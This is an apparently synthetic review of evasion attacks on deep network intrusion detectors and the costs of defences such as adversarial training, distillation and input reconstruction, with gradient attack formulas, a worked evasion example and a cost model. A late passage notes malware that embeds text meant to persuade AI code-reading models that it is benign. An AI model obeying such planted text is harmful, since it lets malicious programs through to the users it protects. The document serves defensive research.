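# The costs of defending deep intrusion detectors against adversarial examples: adversarial training, distillation and input reconstruction

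## Deep intrusion detectors, evasion attacks and the defences against them

A network intrusion detection system monitors the traffic on a computer network and raises an alarm when traffic looks like an attack. Older systems match traffic against signatures, which are stored patterns from known attacks. Signatures cause few false alarms, but they miss attacks that have no signature yet and become outdated as attackers change their methods, as Ennaji, De Gaspari and colleagues explain in *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024). To depend less on hand-written rules, researchers turned to machine learning and, more recently, to deep neural networks. These networks score very well on test data, but they are vulnerable to evasion attacks, in which an attacker makes small, well-chosen changes to malicious traffic and can often get the network to classify it as benign.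 Every known defence requires extra computing, reduces accuracy on ordinary traffic or needs ongoing maintenance.

### From packets to a score

Most of these detectors use numerical summaries of traffic rather than the contents of packets. Software first groups packets into flows, each made up of the packets that two machines exchange in one connection. It then computes numbers called features for each flow, such as its duration, the number of bytes sent in each direction, the shortest, mean and longest gaps between packets, and how often certain protocol flags appear. CICFlowMeter, a widely used program for this step, produces about 80 features per flow.

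Engineers rescale the features to comparable ranges and feed them to the neural network, which returns a score, typically between 0 and 1. The operator picks a threshold, and any flow that scores above it triggers an alarm. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, set the threshold so that only 1% of a set of benign flows scored above it. On a real network, benign flows vastly outnumber attacks, so even a 1% rate can produce many false alarms.

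Supervised classifiers learn from labelled benign and malicious flows, and training adjusts the network until its scores agree with the labels. Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems and Defense Mechanisms*, built three typical ones. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a stack of fully connected layers. The convolutional network (CNN) slides small filters along the feature list, and the C-LSTM is a hybrid that adds layers designed for sequences. All three classified about 98.7% of test flows correctly.

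An anomaly detector works without examples of attacks. It is usually an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Saini, Chennamaneni and Sawyerr (2024), in *A Review of the Duality of Adversarial Learning in Network Intrusion*, explain that engineers train the autoencoder only on normal traffic and use the reconstruction error as the score, since the network reconstructs unfamiliar traffic badly. Such a detector can in principle flag new kinds of attack. It also flags unusual but harmless traffic, and Ennaji and colleagues note that anomaly detection generally produces more false alarms than signature-based detection.

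### Adversarial examples, FGSM and PGD

*NetDiffuser* (2026) credits the term "adversarial example" to Szegedy and co-authors, who showed that imperceptibly small changes to an input could make a classifier get it wrong. For a detector f and a malicious flow with features x, an adversarial example is an altered flow x_adv such that

f(x_adv) = benign, and ‖x_adv − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

The left side of the inequality is the largest change to any single feature, and ε, the perturbation budget, is the largest such change that the attacker is assumed to make. How much a given ε changes a feature depends on the scale of the features. Zaro measured ε on a standardised logarithmic scale, where ε = 0.2 roughly doubles a typical feature and ε = 0.5 multiplies it by about five.

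The two standard ways to find such a flow both use the loss L, the quantity that training makes small; it is large when the detector's score disagrees with the true label y. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, gives for each feature the direction in which a change raises the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step of full size in that direction, with θ standing for the network's parameters:

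x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) ).

Here Π is the projection, which moves any feature that is more than ε from its original value back to a distance of ε. PGD starts from x itself or from a random point close to it.

In an invented example, a malicious flow has three features: the shortest, mean and longest gap between its packets, with x = (0.20, 0.30, 0.60) seconds. The detector computes z = −4x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ − 1 and turns it into a score, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). For this flow z = 0.3 and the score is 0.57, above the threshold of 0.5, so the detector raises an alarm. The loss for a malicious flow is minus the logarithm of the score, and its gradient with respect to x is (1.70, −1.28, −0.85). FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient. With ε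 = 0.1 it moves the flow to (0.30, 0.20, 0.50), where z = −0.6 and the score is 0.35, so the detector classifies the flow as benign.

No such flow can exist, however, because its mean gap is shorter than its shortest gap. PGD with α = 0.04 reaches (0.24, 0.26, 0.56) after one step. The score there is 0.485, just under the threshold, and the three values are consistent with one another. Two more steps, with clipping, would bring PGD to the same impossible point as FGSM, because this toy detector is linear and the signs of its gradient never change. In a deep network the signs vary across the input space, so PGD usually finds stronger adversarial examples than FGSM within the same budget, but it must compute a gradient at every step.

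### What the attacker knows

Both methods need the gradient, and therefore the model's parameters. An attack with that access is a white-box attack. Zhang and colleagues consider it useful mainly to designers testing their own systems, since an outsider will rarely have the model. A black-box attacker sends traffic, observes whether it gets through, adjusts it and tries again. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the training data. An attacker without access to the model can train a substitute, compute adversarial examples on it, and hope they transfer to the target.

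These differences had a large effect in Zaro's results for a small CNN at ε = 0.5. Random changes of that size left detection at 96.7%. PGD computed on a substitute model lowered it to 75.8%, and white-box PGD lowered it to 22.0%. SimBA, a black-box attack that reads the detector's score and tries changes one feature at a time, lowered it to 18.7% on a smaller sample of flows. A defence tested only against transferred attacks may therefore look much better than it is. Hiding the gradients would not have protected this detector from an attacker who could read its exact scores, though most outsiders would get less feedback than that.

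An attacker designs an adaptive attack with knowledge of the defence in place. If a defence works by making gradients useless, for instance, the attacker can switch to a different loss or to an attack that needs no gradients. Zhang and colleagues note that Carlini and co-authors defeated defences for image classifiers by constructing new loss functions. According to Ennaji and colleagues, intrusion detection research has only partially addressed adaptive attacks. Most robust accuracies in this literature are therefore better read as upper limits.

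### Why a flow is not an image

An attacker who alters an image can change each pixel independently and mainly has to keep a human from noticing. People don't look at flow features, so the main constraints on altering network traffic are that it must remain valid and still carry out the attack. Alatwi and Morisset (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain*, report an argument by Abusnaina and co-authors that generic image attacks are poorly suited to flows because real packets must be able to produce the altered flow, and its features depend heavily on one another.

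An attacker cannot change some features. Zaro treated 42 of 82 as changeable and left the server's replies, the protocol fields and the flags alone, on the principle that an attacker controls what its own machine sends and when. Other features depend on those the attacker changes. Bytes per second must equal total bytes divided by duration, and a mean must lie between the minimum and maximum. *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* (2026) sorts the features of one common dataset into those the attacker modifies, those to recalculate afterwards and those that stay fixed. Categorical features also have to follow rules. A flow uses one protocol, so it cannot be 0.6 TCP and 0.5 UDP, and each protocol supports only certain services.

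Many published attacks ignore these rules. Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, ran seven standard attacks on an MLP and found that up to 80.3% of the adversarial examples were invalid because they broke the rules. FGSM and PGD often broke them because they alter every feature at once. Removing the invalid examples reduced the damage by 52% to 99.8% for most attacks, and the researchers concluded that earlier tests may substantially overstate the danger.

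Zaro's results suggest that this conclusion is too optimistic. Between 74% and 93% of Zaro's altered flows also broke a rule, such as the one for bytes per second. But when Zaro reran the attacks and recalculated the dependent features after every step, SimBA at ε = 0.5 still cut the CNN's detection to 20.7%, about the same as before. The results probably differ because Grini and colleagues filtered finished examples, whereas Zaro built the rules into the attack, as a competent attacker would. The attack could then search for changes that satisfied the rules, much as the short PGD step did in the example above.

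Even if a list of features is consistent, there may be no sequence of packets that would produce it. Researchers therefore distinguish feature-space attacks, which edit the feature values, from problem-space attacks, which produce real, working traffic. Nearly all the attacks described so far are feature-space attacks, and training against them may not protect a detector from real altered traffic.

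### How often evasion succeeds: the 2022 experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested their three networks with five black-box attacks from image research, using 50,000 malicious flows. The attacker learned only whether a flow had passed. It could change 22 features, each by at most 20%, but could not flip their signs. The mean plus or minus the standard deviation also had to stay within the minimum and maximum. A flow that broke these rules counted as a failed attempt.

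The best attacks succeeded in 35.7% of attempts against both the MLP and the C-LSTM. Against the CNN, no attack succeeded more than 21.9% of the time. Pointwise, which adds noise until a flow passes the detector and then restores as many features as it can, needed about 360 queries per success and changed the permitted features by less than half a percent on average. Another attack, which estimates the gradient from queries, succeeded less often and needed about 95,000 queries per success, enough that a defender has a fair chance of noticing.

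The 35.7% is an average over attack types with very different results. Almost no altered flows from the denial-of-service tool Hulk evaded detection, while Pointwise disguised 68% of the flows from another flooding tool, HOIC, against all three networks. The sample contained nine attack types at about 10% each, and a different mix would have given a different average. One of the nine was infiltration traffic, which multi-class versions of the same networks labelled as benign more than 90% of the time even when it was unaltered, so some of the apparent success may be due more to weak detectors than to the perturbations.

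The description of the 22 features as "time-based" is also only partly accurate. Sixteen are timings, but the other six are counts of bytes or packets, and the attacks changed these most. They altered one forward packet count by 11.5% on average and hardly changed the idle times. Seven of the 22 features describe traffic that the victim's machine sends, which Zaro regards as beyond an attacker's control. On the other hand, the 20% cap and the feedback, which is only pass or block, are fairly strict limits. The figure is much more useful as evidence that evasion is feasible under moderate limits than as an estimate of how often it would work on a live network.

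Detectors that use several kinds of network are still vulnerable, because adversarial flows crafted against one network can also evade another. In the multi-class setting, 90% of the adversarial flows crafted against the C-LSTM also evaded the MLP, compared with 46% in the simpler benign-or-malicious setting.

### Four defences

In adversarial training, the defender generates adversarial examples, labels them correctly and trains the detector on them, usually alongside the original flows.

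Defensive distillation changes the training targets. The defender trains one network, then trains a second, normally of the same design, on the first one's softened outputs (for example, 0.8 malicious and 0.2 benign instead of just "malicious"). This is meant to shrink the gradients that FGSM and PGD use.

Knowledge distillation trains a small student network to imitate a larger teacher. It is usually used to reduce the computing resources that detection requires, and any gain in robustness is a by-product that must be shown separately.

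Input reconstruction can leave the classifier unchanged. A generative model or autoencoder rebuilds each incoming flow, either to remove the perturbation before classification (purification) or to score how abnormal the flow is.

Papers sometimes conflate the two kinds of distillation. Zhang and colleagues, for example, list "network distillation" as a defence but describe the procedure of the other kind, in which a student learns from a more complex teacher.

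### The datasets and their flaws

Four public datasets recur in experiments on these defences. The oldest is NSL-KDD, a cleaned version of the KDD Cup 1999 data. *What Does Normal Even Mean?* (2025) reports that it has 148,517 records with 41 features and that the cleaning removed redundant records. *ST-GAT* (2026) lists unrealistic class proportions and the absence of encrypted traffic among the known problems of the KDD family. The traffic also dates from the 1990s, so it is a poor guide to modern networks.

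UNSW-NB15, from the University of New South Wales, has about 2.5 million records and nine kinds of attack. Its main weakness is that its traffic was emulated in a laboratory, and such traffic tends to be simpler than real traffic. Goldschmidt and Chudá (2025), in *Network Intrusion Datasets*, found that most of the 89 datasets they surveyed have the same weakness. They cite work by Catillo and co-authors showing that many denial-of-service attacks in public datasets would have failed.

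The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity released CIC-IDS2017, which covers five days of traffic, and then the larger CSE-CIC-IDS2018. In the second dataset, 50 machines attacked a mock organisation of 420 machines and 30 servers over ten days, producing over 16 million flows and 14 types of attack. Some types have very few flows. Zhang and colleagues counted 87 for SQL injection, so a success rate for that type is based on very little data.

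Critics have found errors in both. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) points to wrong labels and an unrealistic separation in time between attacks and benign traffic. *Binary and Multiclass Cyberattack Classification on GeNIS Dataset* (2025) recounts reports of faulty feature extraction and a basic misunderstanding of TCP in CICFlowMeter, and of a wrongly implemented Hulk attack. Engelen and co-authors published corrections to CIC-IDS2017, and Lanvin and co-authors showed that such errors substantially change measured detection performance.

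Zaro started from a release of CIC-IDS2017 with corrected labels and still removed about 18% of the flows, nearly all of them exact duplicates. If copies of a flow appear in both the training and test sets, a detector can score well by memorizing them, and near-copies from a single attack session have a similar effect. To test this, Zaro replaced the random split with one that trained on the earliest 70% of each kind of traffic and tested on the rest. The CNN's detection rate on unaltered attacks fell from 99.9% to 96.2%. Under the strongest attack within ε = 0.2, its detection rate fell from 90.9% to 80.3%, so the usual random split had added about ten points to its apparent robustness.

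## How the cost of a defence is measured

A defence can raise a detector's robust accuracy and still leave the network's operator worse off, because of the computing it needs or the errors it adds. Researchers seldom state these costs in a form that an operator could use. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) examined 88 papers on machine-learning attacks and defences, all from four leading security conferences. The attack papers measured cost in queries, while the defence papers measured it in lost performance. Only three of the 88 gave any cost in money, and none counted human labour.

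### Four costs and their units

Training computation is the processor time needed to produce a working detector. It is measured in hours on stated hardware, or as a multiple of the training time without the defence. A multiple means little unless the undefended time is also given. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) trained networks with one to five hidden layers on a corrected version of CSE-CIC-IDS2018 in 7 to 37 seconds each. A defence that made training ten times longer would add about six minutes at most. In *A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Zhao and Hassan (2026) measured 17.1 hours for a full run of the slowest detector they tested, and the same multiple would extend that to about a week.

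Measured training time also depends on which steps are counted. In *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) built malware detectors, most of which took over 100 hours to train. Most of that time was spent not on fitting the models but on running each file in an emulator to record its behaviour, which took about 8.1 seconds per file. They left out the time needed to write detection rules by hand because they could only guess how many days it takes. For a detector like this, a defence that affects only model fitting may add little to the total.

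Computation in operation is the time and memory the detector uses for each flow. Speed is given in milliseconds per flow or flows per second. A network with 10 million flows a day averages about 116 per second, so a detector that handles them one at a time has less than 9 milliseconds for each, and less at busy hours. Input reconstruction runs a second neural network on every flow, and this has to fit within the same limit.

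Speed and delay are separate measurements. Zhao and Hassan studied detectors that represent a network as a graph whose nodes are machines and whose edges are connections. When they replayed recorded traffic, most of these detectors kept up with it, but none could raise an alert as an event arrived, because they first collect traffic into a batch. The median wait was 40 minutes.

Errors on ordinary traffic are the false alarms and missed attacks that occur when nobody is trying to fool the detector, each counted per day. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) describes a case in which a defence increases these errors. Attackers often disguise malware by adding harmless content to it. A "monotone" detector is immune to this because adding content can never lower its score, but for the same reason it cannot count harmless content as evidence that a program is benign. Incer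 and co-authors, who built such a detector, reported a drop of about 13% in detection and called it the cost of security. The loss may be avoidable, since Herzog and colleagues report a monotone design for Android malware that matches the best detectors on unaltered samples, although it protects only against attacks that add content.

Retraining cost is the cost of one update multiplied by the number of updates. An update includes collecting and labelling new traffic, retraining the detector, resetting the alarm threshold and testing the result. Weekly training that takes two hours uses 104 hours a year, and a defence that multiplies training time by ten raises this to 1,040. A defence can also make updates more frequent. elShehaby and Matrawy note that the robustness gained from adversarial training often depends on the attack used in training, so a new attack method may require an update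 even when the traffic has not changed.

Resetting the threshold can add random variation to the results. Two of the detectors that Zhao and Hassan tested choose the threshold from a random sample of past traffic. The detection rate of one of them, Euler, varied by 70 percentage points on one dataset across ten samples, with everything else fixed. Variation that large could easily hide the effect of a defence.

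### Why accuracy is a poor measure of errors

Suppose a network carries 10 million flows a day, 1,000 of them malicious, and its detector catches 99% of the malicious flows. A defence leaves this detection rate unchanged but raises the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.5%.

| Per day | False-alarm rate 0.1% | False-alarm rate 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious flows detected | 990 | 990 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 49,995 |
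| Share of alarms that are real | 9.0% | 1.9% |
| Accuracy | 99.90% | 99.50% |

Staff have about 40,000 more alarms to handle each day, yet accuracy falls by only 0.4 points, which most readers of a results table would consider negligible. The extra alarms barely change accuracy because benign flows make up nearly all of the total. For the same reason, a detector that never raised an alarm would score 99.99%, higher than the accuracy in either column.

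Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the general argument with Bayes' theorem. If p is the share of events that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f).

When attacks are rare, 1 − p is close to 1, so the share of alarms that are real depends on how f compares with p·d. Since d cannot exceed 1, p·d cannot exceed p, and only a lower false-alarm rate can make most alarms real. In the example, p is 0.0001, so the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, a tenth of the better figure in the table, for half the alarms to be real.

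Axelsson's example was a small computer installation with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even with perfect detection, a false-alarm rate of 0.001% meant that only 66% of alarms were real, and at 0.1% the share fell to about 2%. Axelsson took studies of operators in power stations and factories to suggest that people lose faith in an alarm system when half its alarms are false. The 50% figure comes from those settings because no one had run such experiments on intrusion detection at the time. Operators do not have to investigate every alarm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes rules for when to respond, on the grounds that acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless.

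The results of elShehaby and Matrawy illustrate both problems. Their network with one hidden layer reached 99.53% accuracy with 12 features and 99.94% with 30, again a difference of 0.4 points. But it missed 5.4% of attacks with 12 features and 0.1% with 30. With 30 features, 99.1% of its alarms were real, but the published figures imply that about 6% of the test flows were malicious. If one flow in 10,000 were malicious, only about 15% of its alarms would be real at the same error rates.

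A comparison of defended and undefended detectors should therefore fix the false-alarm rate and report the detection rate of each. The assumption of 99% detection at 0.1% false alarms is optimistic for some kinds of detector. Zhao and Hassan built a simple detector without a neural network, which ranked first on two of their four datasets by a measure that needs no threshold. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 94% of attack events on one dataset, 62% on another and 9% or less on the other two. At 0.1%, it caught 34% on one dataset and under 4% on the other three.

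### A break-even condition

The total daily cost of a detector is the cost of the attacks it misses, plus the cost of handling its false alarms, plus the cost of running it. A defence is worth having if it lowers this total. Some of the attacks it affects are evasive and some are ordinary, so the condition is

G·m > F·a + M·m + R.

Here G is the number of extra evasive attacks that the defence catches each day, and m is the average cost of a missed attack. F is the number of extra false alarms and a is the cost of handling one. M is the number of extra ordinary attacks that the detector now misses, and R is the added daily cost of computing and retraining. If M is larger than G, no value of m can justify the defence, unless evasive attacks do more harm than ordinary ones.

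In the example above, suppose the ten malicious flows the detector misses each day are evasive and the defence catches half of them. Then G is 5 and F is 39,996. Even if the defence costs nothing to run and misses no additional attacks, it produces about 8,000 extra false alarms for each extra catch. For the defence to be worthwhile, a missed attack must therefore cost more than about 8,000 times as much as a false alarm. If a false alarm takes one minute to dismiss, each extra catch takes 133 hours of work, and the extra alarms would occupy 83 people on eight-hour shifts every day. A serious break-in could well cost that much, but m is an average over everything the detector misses, and many malicious flows are scans or failed password guesses that do little harm.

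Rather than hire those 83 people, an operator would more likely raise the alarm threshold until the false-alarm rate returns to 0.1%, which moves the cost from F to M. The example has 990 ordinary attacks a day, so if their detection rate falls by only half a percentage point, the detector misses five more a day and the whole gain is cancelled. A 13% loss, like the one Incer and co-authors reported for malware, would mean about 129 more misses a day.

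These sums count every flow separately, which can overstate both the value of catching more flows and the cost of false alarms. One intrusion usually produces many flows, and a single alarm may be enough to reveal it, so Zhao and Hassan count an attack campaign as detected if the detector flags at least one of its events. If the five newly caught flows belonged to intrusions that had already set off an alarm, they would add little. Staff can also often dismiss a hundred similar false alarms together, which lowers a.

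A defence for a deep network should have to outperform a smaller undefended network as well as the same deep network without the defence. elShehaby and Matrawy tested about 2,200 configurations and found that shallower networks with fewer features resisted gradient attacks better on average, up to a point, and also trained faster. However, they considered only feature-space attacks.

### How often attackers evade detectors in practice

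The value of G depends on how many evasive attacks there are. If a missed attack does as much harm as 1,000 false alarms, the defence in the example must catch 40 more attacks a day to break even. At a 50% success rate, the network would have to receive 80 evasive flows a day.

Very little published evidence shows attackers computing adversarial examples. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers use simple tactics and that practitioners have therefore given these defences low priority. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures and misuse, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples. They also obtained data from a security company's phishing detector, which had given uncertain results for some 9,000 web pages in July 2022. The great majority of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the others, they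 found tricks that had been known for decades and still worked.

A 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector also suggests that gradients are often unnecessary. The teams that finished first and third relied only on their knowledge of phishing and needed 320 and 608 queries respectively. Simple evasion does happen, but Apruzzese and colleagues could not find the gradient-based evasion that most defences in this literature train and test against. G should count only attacks of a kind that the defence can catch.

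Another reason to expect few such attacks on network intrusion detectors, elShehaby and Matrawy point out, is that the detectors run inside an organisation, where outsiders cannot query them. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) also argues that such attacks are hard to carry out, especially against detectors that operators keep retraining.

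Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a malware prototype that contained text meant to persuade AI models that the program was harmless. Check Point's *AI Evasion* calls it the first documented case of malware that embeds such text to evade AI detection. The attempt failed, and it targeted language models that read code, which are very different from flow classifiers. Still, it shows that at least one malware author had begun to think about AI detectors.

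*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) reports that attacks on machine-learning systems are much more frequent than many practitioners realise. That statement covers every kind of attack, including training-data poisoning and model theft. The paper also cites interviews in which 24% of practitioners had not heard of any of the common attack types, so some evasion may go unrecognised. A successful evasion also triggers no alarm. The lack of reported cases is therefore weak evidence that no attacks occur, and Apruzzese and colleagues say that they cannot yet prove their claim.

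Apruzzese and colleagues assume that an attacker chooses the method that works with the fewest resources. If so, gradient attacks are rare today because simpler methods still succeed, and they could become common once defenders block those methods or someone publishes an easy-to-use tool. Attackers could also turn to black-box search, which needs no gradients, as *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes.

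An operator can include this possibility in the break-even condition by using an expected value. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the network will receive 1,000 evasive flows a day next year, and a 90% chance that it will receive none. If the defence would catch 500 of the 1,000, its expected catch is 50 a day, which is more than the 40 it needs to break even. The case for defending in advance is strongest when a defence takes a long time to introduce. An operator who can retrain a detector within a day or two may do better to prepare the defence, watch for attacks and switch it on when they appear, although the first successful attacks could go unnoticed.

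### Costs and detection under attack

A detector's running cost can also rise during an attack, as Ponte and colleagues found with Windows malware. They tested 37 configurations of a three-stage detector. The first stage compares a file with known signatures. The second uses a fast model to examine the file's contents without running it. The third runs the file in an emulator and passes a record of its behaviour to a neural network. In the standard configuration, the emulator receives every file that the first two stages have not identified as known or malicious, including nearly all benign files. The other 36 configurations also let the fast model clear files as benign, with different thresholds and amounts of training data.

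The standard configuration needed at least 4 seconds per file on average, about ten times as long as the others. One of the fastest still caught about 96% of malware at a false-alarm rate of about 1%. The researchers then altered 700 malware samples by inserting content from benign programs or appending bytes. The standard configuration was the most robust to these changes in nearly every test. The configurations trained on the least data were the weakest. In the fastest of these, the last stage stopped almost no attacks that had passed the first two. An operator who looked only at speed and accuracy on unaltered files would have chosen a system that was much easier to evade.

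The attacks slowed the systems down even when they failed to evade them. Added content made files larger and slower to examine, and files that got past the first two stages went to the emulator. Based on the published timings, the average time per file is roughly 0.26 seconds plus 8.1 seconds multiplied by the share of files that reach the emulator. That is about 0.7 seconds at a share of 5% and 1.9 seconds at 20%. Ponte and colleagues plan to study whether attackers could deliberately overload a detector this way. In the break-even condition, R should therefore include the computing cost during an attack. The study probably understates how easy evasion is, because none of its attacks targeted the last stage or used feedback from the complete system.

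Many evaluations omit attacks on the detector. Zhao and Hassan examined five graph-based systems and found that the original researchers had tested all of them only on clean traffic. The pair then attacked the three systems whose code allowed it, using four datasets. Their attack uses the detector's gradients to choose harmless-looking connections, then adds them from a machine the attacker already controls so that a malicious connection no longer stands out.

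In four of the 12 combinations of detector and dataset, the detector had flagged no malicious connections, leaving nothing to hide. In three of the other eight, two added connections were enough to hide everything the detector had caught, although in one of those it had caught only three malicious connections. Twenty were enough in six of the eight. One detector, Argus, lost none of its 145 detections on the corrected CIC-IDS2017 data even after 50 additions, yet on another dataset two additions hid all 352 of its detections. A detector's robustness on one dataset may therefore be a poor predictor of its robustness on another. Zhao and Hassan describe these results as an upper limit on how easy evasion can be, since the attacker had white-box access. Almost any intruder could easily send two to twenty extra connections, but choosing the right ones without access to the model would be harder.

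## The computing cost of adversarial training

Adversarial training takes far more computing than ordinary training, and nearly all of the extra work happens before the detector is deployed. The defender repeatedly attacks the detector during training, and each attack takes several gradient computations. This can extend training from hours to days for a large image classifier. Most detectors that read flow features are small enough that the same proportional increase adds only minutes or hours.

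### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that keep the loss low on the training flows as they are. Adversarial training looks for parameters that keep it low on the worst version of each flow that an attacker could produce within the budget:

min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here δ is the change to the flow, and E is the average over the labelled flows (x, y) in the training data. Finding the exact maximum is impractical for all but very small networks, so the defender approximates it with an attack, usually PGD. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) trace this version to Madry and co-authors. They add that it was among the few defences to withstand the attacks that Athalye and co-authors used to break many others in 2018.

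Each training step uses a batch of labelled flows, for example 64. The defender holds the weights fixed, moves each flow to a random point within ε of the original and runs K steps of PGD to raise the loss. The defender then computes the loss on the altered flows with their true labels and adjusts the weights to lower it. Changing the weights changes the gradients, so the altered flows are out of date and the defender has to run the attack again the next time the same flows come up.

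### Counting the passes

Neural networks compute a score in a forward pass and gradients in a backward pass. If one forward and one backward pass together count as one unit, ordinary training costs one unit per update. A K-step PGD attack costs K units, because every step needs a fresh gradient, and the weight update costs one more:

cost per update = K + 1.

With K = 10, the total is 11 units. Many defenders also train on the unaltered batch to protect clean accuracy, which brings the total to 12.

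Measured times fit the formula well. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, timed three kinds of adversarial training on one graphics card. The three methods require one, two and eight units of computation per update by this count, and took 13.1, 25.4 and 104.9 seconds for each pass through the data. Shafahi and colleagues found that seven-step PGD training on a larger network took 5,418 minutes, against 780 minutes for ordinary training. That is about 7 times as long, rather than the 8 times the formula predicts, possibly because an attack step can skip the gradients for the weights and the program loads each batch only once.

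A defender can often reduce the computation by attacking only the malicious flows in each batch, since an attacker wants malicious flows to look benign and seldom has a reason to make benign flows look malicious. If a share p of the flows is malicious, the computation falls to about 1 + pK units. For K = 10, that is 6 units when half the flows are malicious and 2 when a tenth are.

Adversarial training doesn't change the finished detector's size or speed. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* (Nasir, Javed and colleagues, 2026) reports an inference time of 0.8 milliseconds both with and without it.

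### Adversarial examples made once

Papers on intrusion detection also use the name "adversarial training" for a procedure that takes much less computation. The defender trains a detector normally, attacks it once to produce a fixed set of adversarial examples, adds these to the training data with correct labels and trains again. The computation for the attack is then spread over the whole of training. The table gives the units per training flow for 20 passes through the data (epochs) and K = 10.

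| Procedure | Units per flow |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 20 |
| PGD training on altered flows only | 220 |
| PGD training on altered and unaltered flows | 240 |
| Fixed set, if a trained detector already exists | 50 |
| Fixed set, including training of the first detector | 70 |

Training on the fixed set takes less than a third as much computation as full PGD training, but it doesn't solve the min-max problem. The examples exploit the weaknesses of the first detector. The retrained detector has different weights and different weaknesses, which an attacker can look for by computing new gradients. A paper that reports little training computation and high robust accuracy may have used this procedure and then tested with the same examples computed against the first detector, so readers need to check whether the attack was rerun on the final model.

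### "Free" training

Shafahi and colleagues found a way to get the attack's gradients at almost no extra cost. The backward pass that computes gradients for the weights can also compute them for the input, and ordinary training never uses the latter. Their method uses both:

1. Run one forward and one backward pass on the batch with the current perturbation δ added.
2. Use the weight gradients to update the weights.
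3. Use the input gradient to move δ by ε in the direction of its sign, then clip δ to the budget.
4. Repeat on the same batch, m times in all, and carry δ over to the next batch as its starting point.

The defender divides the number of epochs by m to keep the total number of updates the same. With m = 8, training on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, took 785 minutes, five more than ordinary training. Robust accuracy against 20-step PGD was 46.8%, compared with 45.8% for the model trained with seven-step PGD. Clean accuracy was 86.0%, compared with 87.3% for PGD training and 95.0% for ordinary training. The network sees the same batch m times in a row, and clean accuracy dropped sharply when m was large.

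Free adversarial training avoids extra computing time only in comparison with a long ordinary training run. Wong and colleagues added two general speed-ups, a learning rate that rises and then falls and lower-precision arithmetic. Seven-step PGD training then reached 45% robust accuracy in 10 epochs, while free training needed 80 shorter ones. Both runs took about 17.5 minutes.

More recent results are also unfavourable to free training. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, used over twenty methods to train models with the same network and settings, then tested them with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. On CIFAR-10, free training reached 44.3% robust accuracy in 1,979 seconds, while N-FGSM, a single-step method, reached 47.8% in slightly less time. However, *Defense That Attacks* (2025) still uses free training to produce the robust models for its experiments.

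### Single-step training and catastrophic overfitting

Single-step or "fast" training replaces PGD with one FGSM step, so an update takes two units of computation. Researchers had long dismissed this because the resulting models failed against PGD. Wong and colleagues made it work by starting from a random point within the budget instead of from the original image. They then took a step of 1.25ε and clipped the result. With the two speed-ups, their method trained a model to 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in about 6 minutes.

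They concluded that fast training was as effective as PGD training, but their own results show that it was faster and less robust. In longer runs with the same speed-ups, the fast model reached 46.1% robust accuracy in 12 minutes, and the seven-step PGD model reached 50.7% in 69 minutes. The two methods appear equal only when fast training is compared with the 45.8% that Madry and co-authors had published earlier for a different network.

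Single-step adversarial training can fail completely. When Wong and colleagues started from the original image, or took a step of 2ε, robust accuracy against PGD ended at 0.00%, a failure they named catastrophic overfitting. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) distinguishes it from robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy declines gradually as training continues. In one run reported in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026), robust accuracy fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch.

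In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) link the collapse to the attack's fixed step size. They trained a model with a budget of 8/255, which lets each colour value change by up to 8 levels out of 255, and then tested it with FGSM steps of other sizes. After the collapse, the model resisted a step of 6/255 but was fooled by one of 2/255. It had learned to give the right answer at about the distance where the training attack always landed, while the loss surface at shorter distances had become badly distorted. PGD takes smaller steps and finds the errors there.

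The training loss does not reveal the collapse, because the single-step attack used in training no longer finds adversarial examples. Pan tested points on the line between the weights after a collapse and a running average of the weights, which was still robust. Along that line the training loss varied by no more than 7.5%, while robust accuracy fell by 69% to 77% of its value. Clean accuracy rose during the collapse, and so did the score on a three-step PGD test, which reached 86%. Only the ten-step test revealed the failure. A defender who uses single-step training therefore has to keep running a strong attack on held-out data. Running ten-step PGD on 1,000 images after every epoch would add about a tenth to the computation needed for plain single-step training on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

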